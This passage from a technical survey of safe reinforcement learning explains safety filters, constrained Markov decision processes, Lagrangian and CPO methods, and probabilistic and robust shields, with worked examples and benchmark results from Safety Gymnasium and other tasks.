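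The last claim rests on a simple observation. In any state, the actions that can come out of a perfect filter are exactly the safe ones. The best result over all proposals is therefore the best result over all safe actions:

max over all *a* of [*r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E *V*(next state)] = max over safe *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V*(next state)].

The optimal values in the two problems satisfy the same equation, which has only one bounded solution because of discounting. A learner can therefore maximise reward without accounting for safety and, combined with the filter, still perform as well as the best safe policy.

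### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheel-drive car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point in a walled square with four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as it can without crossing the surrounding walls. The sensors supply 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for a grid, so the filters use a neural network trained for two million steps to learn a fallback policy and an approximate safety value.

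The value-based filter overrides the policy when the network's safety estimate is too low. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car stops. For comparison, Oh and colleagues trained one agent without a filter, using the same learning algorithm as the filtered agents, soft actor-critic (SAC), and ending each episode at the first violation. They trained another with CPO, which limits expected cost. They ran each method five times, with 100,000 steps per run for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

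| Method | Violations in Goal | Violations in Circle | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | 0 | 0 | level with plain SAC in Goal, clearly the highest in Circle |
| SAC with value-based filter | fewer than SAC and CPO | fewer than SAC and CPO | level with plain SAC in both |
| Plain SAC | second most | most | as above |
| CPO | most | second most | far behind in both; caught up with plain SAC after much longer training |

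Oh and colleagues show the returns and the nonzero violation counts only as curves, so the table ranks them. The violation count of zero is the firmest result, but it covers only the training of the task policy. It excludes any crashes during the two million steps in which the fallback policy learned what to avoid, at least 13 times as many steps as the task policy's own training. Such crashes are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot they are what the method is meant to prevent, so the fallback policy would have to be trained in a simulator that closely matches the robot. The rollout filter also needs that simulator at every step.

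Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The value-based one lets some unsafe actions through, and the rollout filter rejects a safe action whenever the learned fallback fails to find an existing escape. The good returns therefore suggest that an approximate filter can be permissive enough on tasks like these, although the theorem does not establish this. In Circle, high speed near the walls earns reward but also causes crashes, so the filter probably helped by sparing the learner many wasted attempts.

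### Where performance is lost

The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best risk-free policy. If every fast route involves some risk, as in the windy delivery task that Könighofer and colleagues used to test shields, the filtered policy will be slower than an unfiltered one. If wind gusts have no upper bound, as in a model with normally distributed noise, every state may carry some risk of failure. Ω* is then empty, and there is no risk-free policy to compare with.

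The theorem also doesn't cover filters that block safe actions. The barrier filter in the braking example blocks safe actions whenever it reduces a harmless acceleration, and so does a filter that allows only a convex part of the safe inputs. If the best safe policy uses one of the blocked actions, training can't recover the lost performance. Retuning a filter during training breaks another of the theorem's assumptions, because it changes the learner's environment.

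The performance result also does not cover a finished policy that was trained without the filter. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such policies kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept overriding them, which made the system oscillate. The filtered system is safe, but its policy was optimal for the environment without the filter.

A filter that makes the smallest possible correction at every step can still interfere a great deal in total. Autenrieb and colleagues compared four filters that enforced the same barrier conditions on their simulated drone, which a simple controller steered towards a goal from 100 starting points. For each filter, they added up the squared changes to the controller's commands over 90 steps.

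| Filter | Mean total correction | Mean time per step | What it uses besides the barrier conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms | the proposed input |
| Barrier filter aiming at a low task cost | 188.8 | 0.50 ms | a cost function for the task |
| Filter with learned cost of future corrections | 101.3 | 3.31 ms | the controller's rule for every state |
| Predictive filter, 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms | the controller's rule for every state |

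In one of these flights, the controller's opening command was safe and the standard filter passed it. The learned filter made a small correction at once, and its total for the flight was 93.6 instead of 218.0. All four filters kept the drone safe and let it reach the goal, so the gain was smoother flight. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related result for a filter trained over whole episodes. Both this filter and a conventional predictive filter hardly intervened when noise was low, but the trained filter did better when noise was high.

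To anticipate future corrections, a filter must predict what the policy will propose next. The filters that halved the total could do this because they had the controller's complete rule. Autenrieb and colleagues trained the learned filter for one fixed controller, and replacing that controller would mean retraining the filter. Its safety guarantee does not depend on the training, however, because every input must still meet the barrier condition, and the learned estimate only influences the choice among inputs that do.

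### When many proposals lead to one input

A learner that converges in theory can still learn slowly or poorly in practice. In the second row of the braking table, the filter replaces proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s² with coasting, so all three earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The learner can't tell from the reward that 1 is closer to the safe range than 3, and if it only tries small changes to its proposals, it may never discover that braking would be better than coasting.

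Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, and the second treats it as the last layer of the policy and calculates how a change in the proposal would affect the corrected input. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both have the same optimum, and test them on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and the control of a building's energy use. With TD3, a learning algorithm for deterministic policies, the version with the filter inside the policy did worse on all tasks but the pendulum, and some runs failed to converge, because the correction removes the information about which way the proposal should move.

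A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed input. This need not change which behaviour is best, since the best safe policy can propose safe inputs directly and incur no penalty. The penalty usually helped. With A2C, an algorithm that trains randomised policies, it improved results markedly on the pendulum and the drone and slightly on energy use, but made navigation slightly worse. In navigation the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so a learner that avoids the edge of the safe set must take a longer route. With suitable remedies, putting the filter inside the policy matched or beat the simpler arrangement under TD3, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

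### Any policy, but not any car

Like a classical shield, a standard filter needs only the current state and the proposed input. Filters that plan corrections ahead require more information about the policy, and training with the filter inside the policy requires access to the policy's parameters.

The discrete-time safety proof covers every policy, because it requires only that each executed input meet the barrier condition. Continuous-time proofs cover slightly fewer policies. *High-order Barrier Functions* assumes that the proposed controller is bounded and locally Lipschitz, meaning roughly that its output cannot jump when the state changes slightly. This excludes a policy that switches abruptly between full throttle and full braking. The performance result covers fewer policies still, because it holds only for those that are near-optimal with the filter in place.

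In exchange, the filter needs the system's dynamics, the limits on its inputs and bounds on any disturbance. If an engineer sets up the braking filter for 5 m/s² but the slope reduces braking to 4 m/s², the filter will let the car reach 10 m/s at 10 m from the wall, where even full braking leads to a collision at about 4.5 m/s. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, which helps only if the engineer has left a margin. Engineers can also estimate the dynamics from data, but this usually guarantees safety only with high probability.

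Oh and colleagues note that an engineer can compute a filter once and use it for any number of policies, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. Worn tyres or a heavier load would change the dynamics, so the engineer would have to compute the filter again.

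## Constrained Markov decision processes

Shields and safety filters check one action at a time, but some safety requirements apply to a total over many actions. A delivery robot might have an energy budget for each trip, or an online service a limit on how often it may fail. No single action breaks such a requirement on its own, and the designer may accept an occasional high total if the average stays low.

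A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a model for requirements of this kind. It adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary MDP. A cost *c*(*s*, *a*) works like a reward, except that the designer limits its total instead of asking for more of it. The task is to find the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

subject to

E[ Σₜ γᵗ *c*(Sₜ, Aₜ) ] ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the budget. With several costs, each has its own budget. A limit on the probability of reaching a bad state is a special case, in which the agent pays a cost of 1 when it first enters a bad state, and later costs count in full.

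### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose an agent chooses once between a risky action, with reward 10 and cost 1, and a safe action, with reward 4 and no cost. Its expected cost must not exceed 0.2. If it takes the risky action with probability *x*, its expected reward is 4 + 6*x* and its expected cost is *x*. The optimal policy therefore sets *x* = 0.2, for an expected reward of 5.2. A deterministic policy must choose the safe action to stay within the limit, so its reward is only 4.

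An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the same policy is optimal wherever the agent starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an expository blog post, shows that a CMDP can lack both properties. Its example has two states, Left and Right, and a discount factor of zero, so only the first step counts. Moving from Left to Right earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second measure, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts at Right earns 1 and scores +1, while one that stays at Left gets zero on both.

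If half the runs start at Left, the agent can always move right from there, because the runs that start at Right offset it. If three quarters start at Left, it can move right only a third of the time. If all of them do, it must stay. The correct choice at Left depends on what happens in runs that never visit Left. A shield for a nonzero probability limit has the same difficulty, because it cannot observe the branches that did not occur. A CMDP planner can handle this by choosing the behaviour on all branches together, in advance.

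### Planning with visit frequencies

The standard planning method, from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, works with the frequency of each action instead of with the policy itself. For a policy π, let

ν(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = *s*, Aₜ = *a*).

This is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action *a* in state *s*. The shares add up to 1. They are useful because expected reward and expected cost are both simple weighted sums of them, so the whole problem becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation that computers solve efficiently:

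maximise Σ ν(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

over all non-negative ν such that

- Σ ν(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ (1 − γ) *d*;
- for every state *s*, Σₐ ν(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) μ(*s*) + γ Σ ν(*s*′, *a*′) P(*s* | *s*′, *a*′).

Here μ(*s*) is the probability of starting in *s*, and the last sum runs over all states *s*′ and actions *a*′. The second condition makes the time spent in each state match the rate at which the agent arrives there. Without it, the programme could put all the agent's time into a profitable state that the agent can seldom reach. As *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) explains, the solution gives the optimal policy directly. In each state, the probability of an action is its share of the time spent there:

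π(*a* | *s*) = ν(*s*, *a*) / Σ ν(*s*, *a*′), with the sum over all actions *a*′.

An optimal policy needs no memory, and with one budget it needs to randomise in at most one state. This follows because a linear programme has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints, and here there is one constraint for each state and one for the budget. Each visited state needs at least one action, so at most one state can have a second.

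Engineers might still prefer a deterministic policy, since it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a system that chooses actions partly at random. But according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, even deciding whether a deterministic policy can meet the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### What a limit on the average permits

In the one-decision example, the optimal policy takes the risk in one run out of five, and each of those runs costs five times the budget. This satisfies the constraint, because only the average counts. A designer who wants to rule such runs out has to choose a different kind of limit, and the choice has a large effect on the reward:

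| Limit | Highest allowed probability of the risky action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of runs at most 0.2 | 0.02 | 4.12 |
| Cost at most 0.2 in every run (almost surely) | 0 | 4 |

The middle row is a limit on conditional value at risk, a measure of tail risk. If the risky action has probability 0.02, it occurs in a fifth of the worst tenth of runs, and the average cost over that tenth is 0.2.

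*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) measured how much this matters for trained agents. In one task from Safety Gymnasium, the benchmark collection that Oh and colleagues used to test safety filters, a simulated car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Some agents had a limit on their average cost. Others had a limit on their average *excess* cost, the amount by which an episode goes over the budget, and training pushed this average close to zero.

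| Limit during training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, agent observes cost so far | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess cost, agent observes cost so far | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess cost, trained on many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The agent in the top row meets its constraint comfortably, but it exceeds the budget in almost three episodes out of ten, and its cost in those episodes is nearly twice the budget. The middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the type of limit. Limiting the excess cost nearly eliminated episodes over budget but reduced the return by 18%. Benchmarks that check only whether the mean cost is below 25 would rank the agent in the top row above both agents with a limit on excess cost.

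Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an ordinary CMDP limits only the expected cost calculated from the start of a run. If a robot reaches a narrow passage full of people, its expected future cost from there may be far above the budget, as long as such situations are rare enough. They instead require the expected future cost to stay below a limit after every history that can occur.

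Under this rule the best policy may need memory. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in one of two states and then moves to a third, where an action earns 1 and costs 1. The limit is 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other. A policy that remembers its starting state can take the action in half of all runs, but a memoryless policy can never take it. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but Gan and Mandal give an efficient algorithm for near-optimal policies with memory, which exceed each limit by at most a small chosen amount.

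### The Lagrangian method

The linear programme requires known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. Learning algorithms usually have neither, so the most common approach is to multiply the cost by a Lagrange multiplier λ and subtract the result from the reward. The method repeats the following steps.

1. Train the policy for a while on the adjusted reward *r* − λ*c*.
2. Run the policy and measure its average total cost.
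3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η × (average cost − *d*)), where η is a step size. The price rises if the policy is over budget and falls if it is under.

In the one-decision example, the correct Lagrange multiplier is 6. After the penalty, the risky action is worth 10 − 6 = 4, the same as the safe one, so a policy that takes the risk one time in five scores as well as any other. The multiplier also gives the extra reward per unit of added budget, so raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 would let the agent earn 0.6 more.

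But the method does not settle at 6. Suppose the agent learns the best response to each price before the price changes, with η = 1 and a first price of 5.9:

| Round | λ | Adjusted value of the risky action | Best response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 4.1 | always risky | 1 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | always safe | 0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 | always safe | 0 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 3.7 | always safe | 0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 3.9 | always safe | 0 |
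| 6 | 5.9 | 4.1 | always risky | 1 |

The cycle then repeats. Averaged over five rounds, the agent takes the risk exactly one time in five, but it does not have the optimal policy in any round. Stopping training in round 1 or 6 would produce an agent whose cost is five times the budget.

A simulation in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* produces the same kind of oscillation on a similar problem when the Lagrange multiplier changes slowly compared with the policy. When the multiplier changes quickly compared with the policy, the policy converges, though not fast. Neural networks add a delay because the policy takes time to respond to a higher multiplier, which meanwhile keeps rising and overshoots.

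This oscillation resembles that of a thermostat that reacts too late, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats it as a feedback control problem. Its controller reduces the oscillation by estimating disturbances and compensating for them. The usual update of the Lagrange multiplier is a special case of this method. Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the square of the deviation from the budget. With a penalty of ½(*x* − 0.2)² in the one-decision example, the best response to a multiplier of 5.9 is *x* = 0.3 instead of *x* = 1. The next multiplier is then exactly 6, and the next response is 0.2. Real problems are less tidy, but in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), the augmented version also trained more stably and reached the safety threshold much sooner.

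A single Lagrange multiplier for the whole task can also be too crude. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state and reports high returns within the cost limits on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep every new policy within the constraint limit by changing the policy only a little at a time. It does not use a penalty weight that adapts over many rounds.

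1. Run the current policy π and record rewards and costs.
2. For each action, estimate its cost advantage A_C(*s*, *a*), which is how much more the action will eventually cost than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Do the same for reward.
3. Use these advantages to predict the cost of a slightly different policy π′:

   predicted cost = current cost + 1/(1 − γ) × E[ π′(*a* | *s*)/π(*a* | *s*) × A_C(*s*, *a*) ].

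4. Choose the π′ with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most *d* and whose average distance from π is at most δ. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the policies within distance δ form the "trust region".

*TRC* (2023) describes how the algorithm solves step 4 approximately in practice, by treating the reward and cost as linear and the distance as quadratic.

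Suppose an agent in the one-decision example starts by taking the risk with probability 0.1, and δ is 0.01. The trust region allows this probability to rise to about 0.14 in the first update and 0.19 in the second. In the third update the budget limits it to 0.2, where it stays without oscillating.

The prediction is exact here because there is only one state. In a longer task it can be wrong, because it relies on states that the old policy visited and a new policy also visits different ones. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that accounts for this error and guarantees that each new policy stays within the budget, but they expected its steps to be too small in practice, especially with a discount factor close to 1. CPO takes larger steps and therefore guarantees only "near-constraint satisfaction" at each iteration.

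Recent results suggest that this promise is weak. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, tested CPO on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, and it did not stay reliably within the cost limit on any of them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged. They argue that no method can guarantee safety during learning without prior knowledge. Their own method requires at least one policy that is safe in every version of the environment that the prior knowledge allows.

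### A constraint and a penalty can be the same thing

The classification being tested groups constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) with the methods that need no objective, and impact penalties with those that need one. The Lagrangian method enforces a constraint by training on a penalised reward, so the difference can't be that constraints are separate from the reward and penalties are part of it.

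The correspondence holds in both directions. If a policy maximises *r* − λ*c* for some positive λ, it is also optimal for the CMDP whose budget equals that policy's expected cost, because a policy with more reward and no more cost would have a higher penalised score. Conversely, Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, the constrained problem and its penalised version have the same optimal value. The optimal constrained policy therefore maximises *r* − λ*c* for the right λ.

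But other policies may also maximise the penalised reward. With a penalty of 6 on the risky action, always taking the risk scores as well as taking it one time in five, even though it is far over budget. Above 6 the best policy never takes the risk, and below 6 it always does. No fixed penalty therefore makes the policy that earns 5.2 the only best one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) argues more generally that no reward function fixed in advance can express every constrained problem. Its solution is a game in which the reward keeps changing in response to the policy.

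A fixed penalty and a budget still differ in what the designer has to specify. Suppose someone doubles all the rewards in the example, so that the actions earn 20 and 8. A fixed penalty of 6 then makes the risky action worth 14, and the agent always takes it. With a budget of 0.2, the Lagrangian method finds the new multiplier, 12, and the optimal policy stays the same. Unlike a penalty weight, the budget is independent of the reward, but the method can enforce it only by finding a multiplier in units of that reward.

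### What the limit needs from the policy

Anyone can check whether any given policy meets an expected-cost limit by running it repeatedly and averaging the total cost per run. If that cost always lies between 0 and 1, about 740 independent runs are enough to estimate the expected cost to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The calculation does not depend on why the policy acts as it does. The estimate applies only to the test conditions, and the test does not lower the policy's cost.

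The standard algorithms for reducing cost need control of the policy's training. The designer can choose any reward, but the guarantee covers only the resulting policy. The agent can also learn the wrong thing about costs from its training signal, as the coin-collecting agent did about rewards. If every hazard in training is red, an agent may learn to avoid red things, and its measured cost will be low until it meets a blue hazard.

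Two adjustments weaken the dependence on training and on reward. The simpler one chooses at random, before each run, between the policy and a fallback with zero cost. If the cost of a run is at most 1 and the policy is chosen with probability 0.2, the expected cost is at most 0.2 for every policy. This is a policy-agnostic way to enforce a CMDP constraint, and it needs no model of the environment beyond the fallback and the upper limit on cost. It is a poor safety measure, since it replaces even harmless policies in four runs out of five and does nothing to prevent harm in the fifth, but it satisfies the constraint because the constraint limits only the average cost.

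In constrained fine-tuning, developers continue to train a finished policy under a cost limit. They don't need the policy's original reward, because they can train it to stay as close as possible to its old behaviour while meeting the limit. For example, if the limit allows a risky action 20% of the time, a policy that takes it 60% of the time would go down to 20%.

The reward does matter for deciding which risks to keep. Suppose two situations are equally common, and in each the policy always takes a risk with a cost of 1. The risk earns an extra reward of 10 in one situation and 1 in the other, and the new limit on average cost is 0.5. Staying as close as possible to the old behaviour, measured by squared difference, means taking the risk half the time in both situations, for an average gain of 2.75. Keeping only the more valuable risk has the same average cost and gains 5. Both policies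 meet the cost limit, so the objective is needed for performance but not for safety. Fine-tuning still requires access to the policy's parameters, so it can't be used on a closed system.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

An agent that observes its remaining budget can adapt its behavior to it. In the method of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, the policy receives a running total that starts at minus the budget and grows with every cost, so it reaches zero when the budget runs out. Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, so the operator can later choose any budget in this range without retraining the agent.

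The same idea works with several budgets. In a harder driving task, one version had separate budgets for hazards, for touching vases and for knocking them about. With all three set to 0, the return was −0.33 and the total cost was 4.30. With all three set to 15, the same trained agents had a return of 14.15 and a total cost of 12.45. The limits can therefore be changed without retraining, but only for an agent that learned to respond to them. If someone appended the remaining budget to the input of an ordinary policy, the policy would not have learned to use it.

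A shield can enforce the cost limit instead. A classical shield is sufficient for a limit that must hold in every run, if its states include the cost so far. A limit on expected cost is harder to enforce. ProSh, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, addresses this problem without a model of the environment.

ProSh gives every state a risk budget *x*, the expected cost that the agent may still incur. Its starting value is the overall limit. A "backup critic", a network trained on experience, estimates Q_b(*s*, *a*), the lowest expected cost achievable after taking action *a* in state *s*. At each step:

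1. The policy gives a probability for each action and a budget for what follows it.
2. The shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate for that action, since a smaller amount could not be enough.
3. The shield averages the budgets, weighted by the probabilities. If the result is within *x*, it leaves the policy's choice alone.
4. Otherwise it mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to *x*. If even that action seems too costly, the shield selects it with certainty.
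5. In the next state, the shield adjusts the budget up or down according to how dangerous the critic estimates that state to be.

In the one-decision example, a policy that always proposes the risky action has an average budget of 1. The limit is 0.2, so the shield gives the safe action a probability of (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0) = 0.8. This is the optimal policy, although the shield has no information about rewards. A policy that proposes the risky action half the time also ends up taking it with probability 0.2. But if the critic wrongly estimates the cost of the risky action at 0.5, and the policy budgets only that much for it, the shield lets the first policy take the risky action with probability 0.4, twice what the limit allows.

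The main safety theorem states how much such errors can matter. Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and let γ_c be the discount factor for costs. If the starting budget *x*₀ is at least the lowest cost that the critic estimates to be achievable (divided by γ_c), then every shielded policy satisfies

expected cost ≤ *x*₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ_c).

The constants differ slightly elsewhere in the paper, but in every version the overshoot vanishes as the critic becomes exact. Before then, the bound can be loose. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.05 permits an overshoot of 10, which was the entire cost limit in four of the six test tasks. The theorem guarantees almost nothing early in training, when the critic has had little training data.

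The theorem requires the policy's action probabilities and a budget for each action. It does not depend on the policy's objective or training method. A policy from another source does not assign budgets, so an engineer would need a rule for setting them, such as giving each action its estimated lowest cost plus the same extra amount. The cost guarantee would still apply, but the shield might use the budget on risks that contribute little to the policy's objective.

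Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, ProSh can reach the best constrained reward as the critic improves. The two-branch example from the section on limited harm shows how it can fall short when transitions are random. With a limit of 0.5, the best policy might be to always take the fatal action in *s*₁ and never in *s*₂. The critic rates both states as equally safe, because each has a harmless action, so ProSh enters either of them with a budget of 0.5. Although the policy assigns its own budgets, it cannot shift the budget for *s*₂ to *s*₁, so it can take the fatal action only half the time in each state. The model-based shield from the same section avoids this by letting the agent assign a separate safety level to every possible next state.

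Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other algorithms, using three training runs per task. The five were CPO, the related algorithm FOCOPS, two Lagrangian methods, and PPO-Sauté, which tracks the remaining budget and changes the agent's objective accordingly.

| Task | Limit | Cost with ProSh | Reward with ProSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | within the limit throughout | above CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté |
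| Hopper | 10 | within the limit throughout | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, below PPO-Sauté |
| Point Circle | 10 | within the limit after a few steps | similar to CPO and FOCOPS, above PPO-Sauté |
| Car Circle | 10 | within the limit after a few steps | very slightly below CPO and FOCOPS, above PPO-Sauté |
| Point Goal | 5 | within the limit on average, but not reliably | below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | 5 | within the limit on average, but not reliably | slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

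In the two Goal tasks, only PPO-Sauté was consistently safe, and it earned almost no reward. ProSh has the best balance of safety and reward in these results, though each task had only three runs. Every policy that ProSh protected had also been trained with the shield as part of its network. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence of how well ProSh would work when added to an already trained policy, although its cost bound does not depend on how the policy was trained.

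## What the guarantees assume about the environment

ProSh's cost bound holds for every policy, but it is only as good as a critic that learned from limited experience. Other guarantees for arbitrary policies also depend on something outside the policy. The shield for the small water tank, for example, stops every policy from emptying the tank or making it overflow, provided that its designer was right about five things:

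- The model is correct. The shield lets a policy open the valve at level 2 because an open valve adds at most 2. If it can add 3, the tank may overflow.
- The rules are complete. The shield has no rule about temperature, so it does nothing to keep the water from boiling.
- The sensor is accurate. If it reads 2 when the level is 3, the shield may let the valve open and the tank overflow.
- The shield controls every action that matters. It cannot stop a policy from adding water through a second pipe.
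- The fallback works. Closing the valve at level 3 is no help if the valve is stuck open.

Researchers have found ways to relax some of these assumptions, usually at the price of more data, more computation or a more cautious shield.

### A set of possible models

When the transition probabilities are unknown, an engineer can estimate them from samples and build the shield as if the estimates were exact. An action that caused no crash in 100 trials then looks free of risk, although its true risk could be several per cent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval, which produces a robust MDP, a model with a set of possible transition probabilities for every state and action. The shield has to keep the risk within the limit even under the worst probabilities in these sets.

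The width of the intervals depends on the number of samples and on how many intervals have to be right at the same time. Suppose a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and the designer wants 95% confidence in all of them together. Dividing the 5% equally leaves each interval a 0.005% chance of being wrong. For an action that never led to a crash, the method then gives these ranges:

| Trials without a crash | Simple estimate of the risk | Highest risk in the interval |
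|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.05% |

The upper end of the estimated range for a transition's probability never reaches zero, because no number of samples can prove that the transition is impossible. The designer therefore has to know which transitions can occur, or at least the smallest probability of any possible transition.

The shield works like the one with safety levels from the section on limited harm, except that the expected safety level must not rise even under the worst probabilities in the set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every shielded policy stays within the risk limit. They also prove, under some further conditions, that the best reward a shielded policy can earn approaches that of the best safe policy as the intervals shrink.

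The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the safety threshold wherever they could be built. Shields built on simple estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the threshold with small and medium samples. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the threshold. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the case for safety rests more on the proof than on these measurements.

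The samples came from a simulator that can run any action from any state. A robot in a real building can't be sampled this way, because someone would first have to put it in every dangerous position.

### Learning the model while the agent acts

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no such simulator. The method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent starts with a crude shield. Every 1,000 episodes, an algorithm uses the agent's experience to update the intervals and compute a new shield.

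This shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action meets this threshold, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. It checks each state separately, so risks can add up over an episode, as they do with a δ-shield.

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random, which makes training less safe. When they restricted these random steps to actions the shield allowed, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five test environments.

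Each experiment ran 100 times. In one environment, a craft collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. Without a shield, 99.2% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, and the average reward was 30.35. The adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes to about 4% and the reward to 8.27. A shield given the true probabilities was similarly safe but had a reward of 19.86, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half at that level of risk.

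In an aircraft task, about 8% of episodes were still unsafe with the adaptive shield. The other plane moved at random, so it took more data to learn than a fixed obstacle.

Choosing a shield's lookahead also requires an assumption about the environment. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

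### A learned model with a trusted backup

For continuous systems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a learned model with a backup controller. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a measure of uncertainty, which is larger where data are scarce.

Like a predictive safety filter, the shield checks before each action whether the backup could still recover afterwards. It predicts a series of regions, one per step, that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield accepts the action if every region is safe and the last one lies in an invariant set, where the backup can keep the system forever. Otherwise the backup takes over.

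Each check has a small probability of being wrong, and adding these up gives a lower bound on safety. In a task with a hopping robot, each check could fail with probability 0.0001 and an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the probability of staying safe was at least 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. Across ten tasks the bounds ranged from 0.90 to 0.99, and the measured probability at the end of training was 1.000 in all of them. In one obstacle course, an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.2 and never completed an episode safely. The shielded agent earned 22.9. (PPO-Lagrangian had no backup controller to rely on, so this was not an even contest.)

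The bound holds only once the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted uncertainty covers its actual errors. Early in training, the model was not well calibrated, and the agent broke the safety rules. The proof also assumes that the dynamics have no sudden jumps and that prediction errors roughly follow a normal distribution.

Goodall and Belardinelli call their proof "policy-agnostic" because it assumes nothing about the structure of the learned policy. It does assume that a backup controller and its invariant set are already available. For the hopping robot, they derived the controller from the simulator's own dynamics, so they already knew the system when they built the shield. Even so, the backup could recover from so few states that the shield intervened at every step, and the robot collected the full bonus for staying upright without any contribution from the learned policy.

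### When the agent cannot observe the state

A shield that looks up the current state in a table must be given that state. If the sensors leave several states possible, the shield can track the belief support, which is the set of all states consistent with the actions and observations so far. After each action, the shield replaces every state in the set with its possible successors, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if the action is safe for every state in the set and leads to a set from which the agent can still stay safe.

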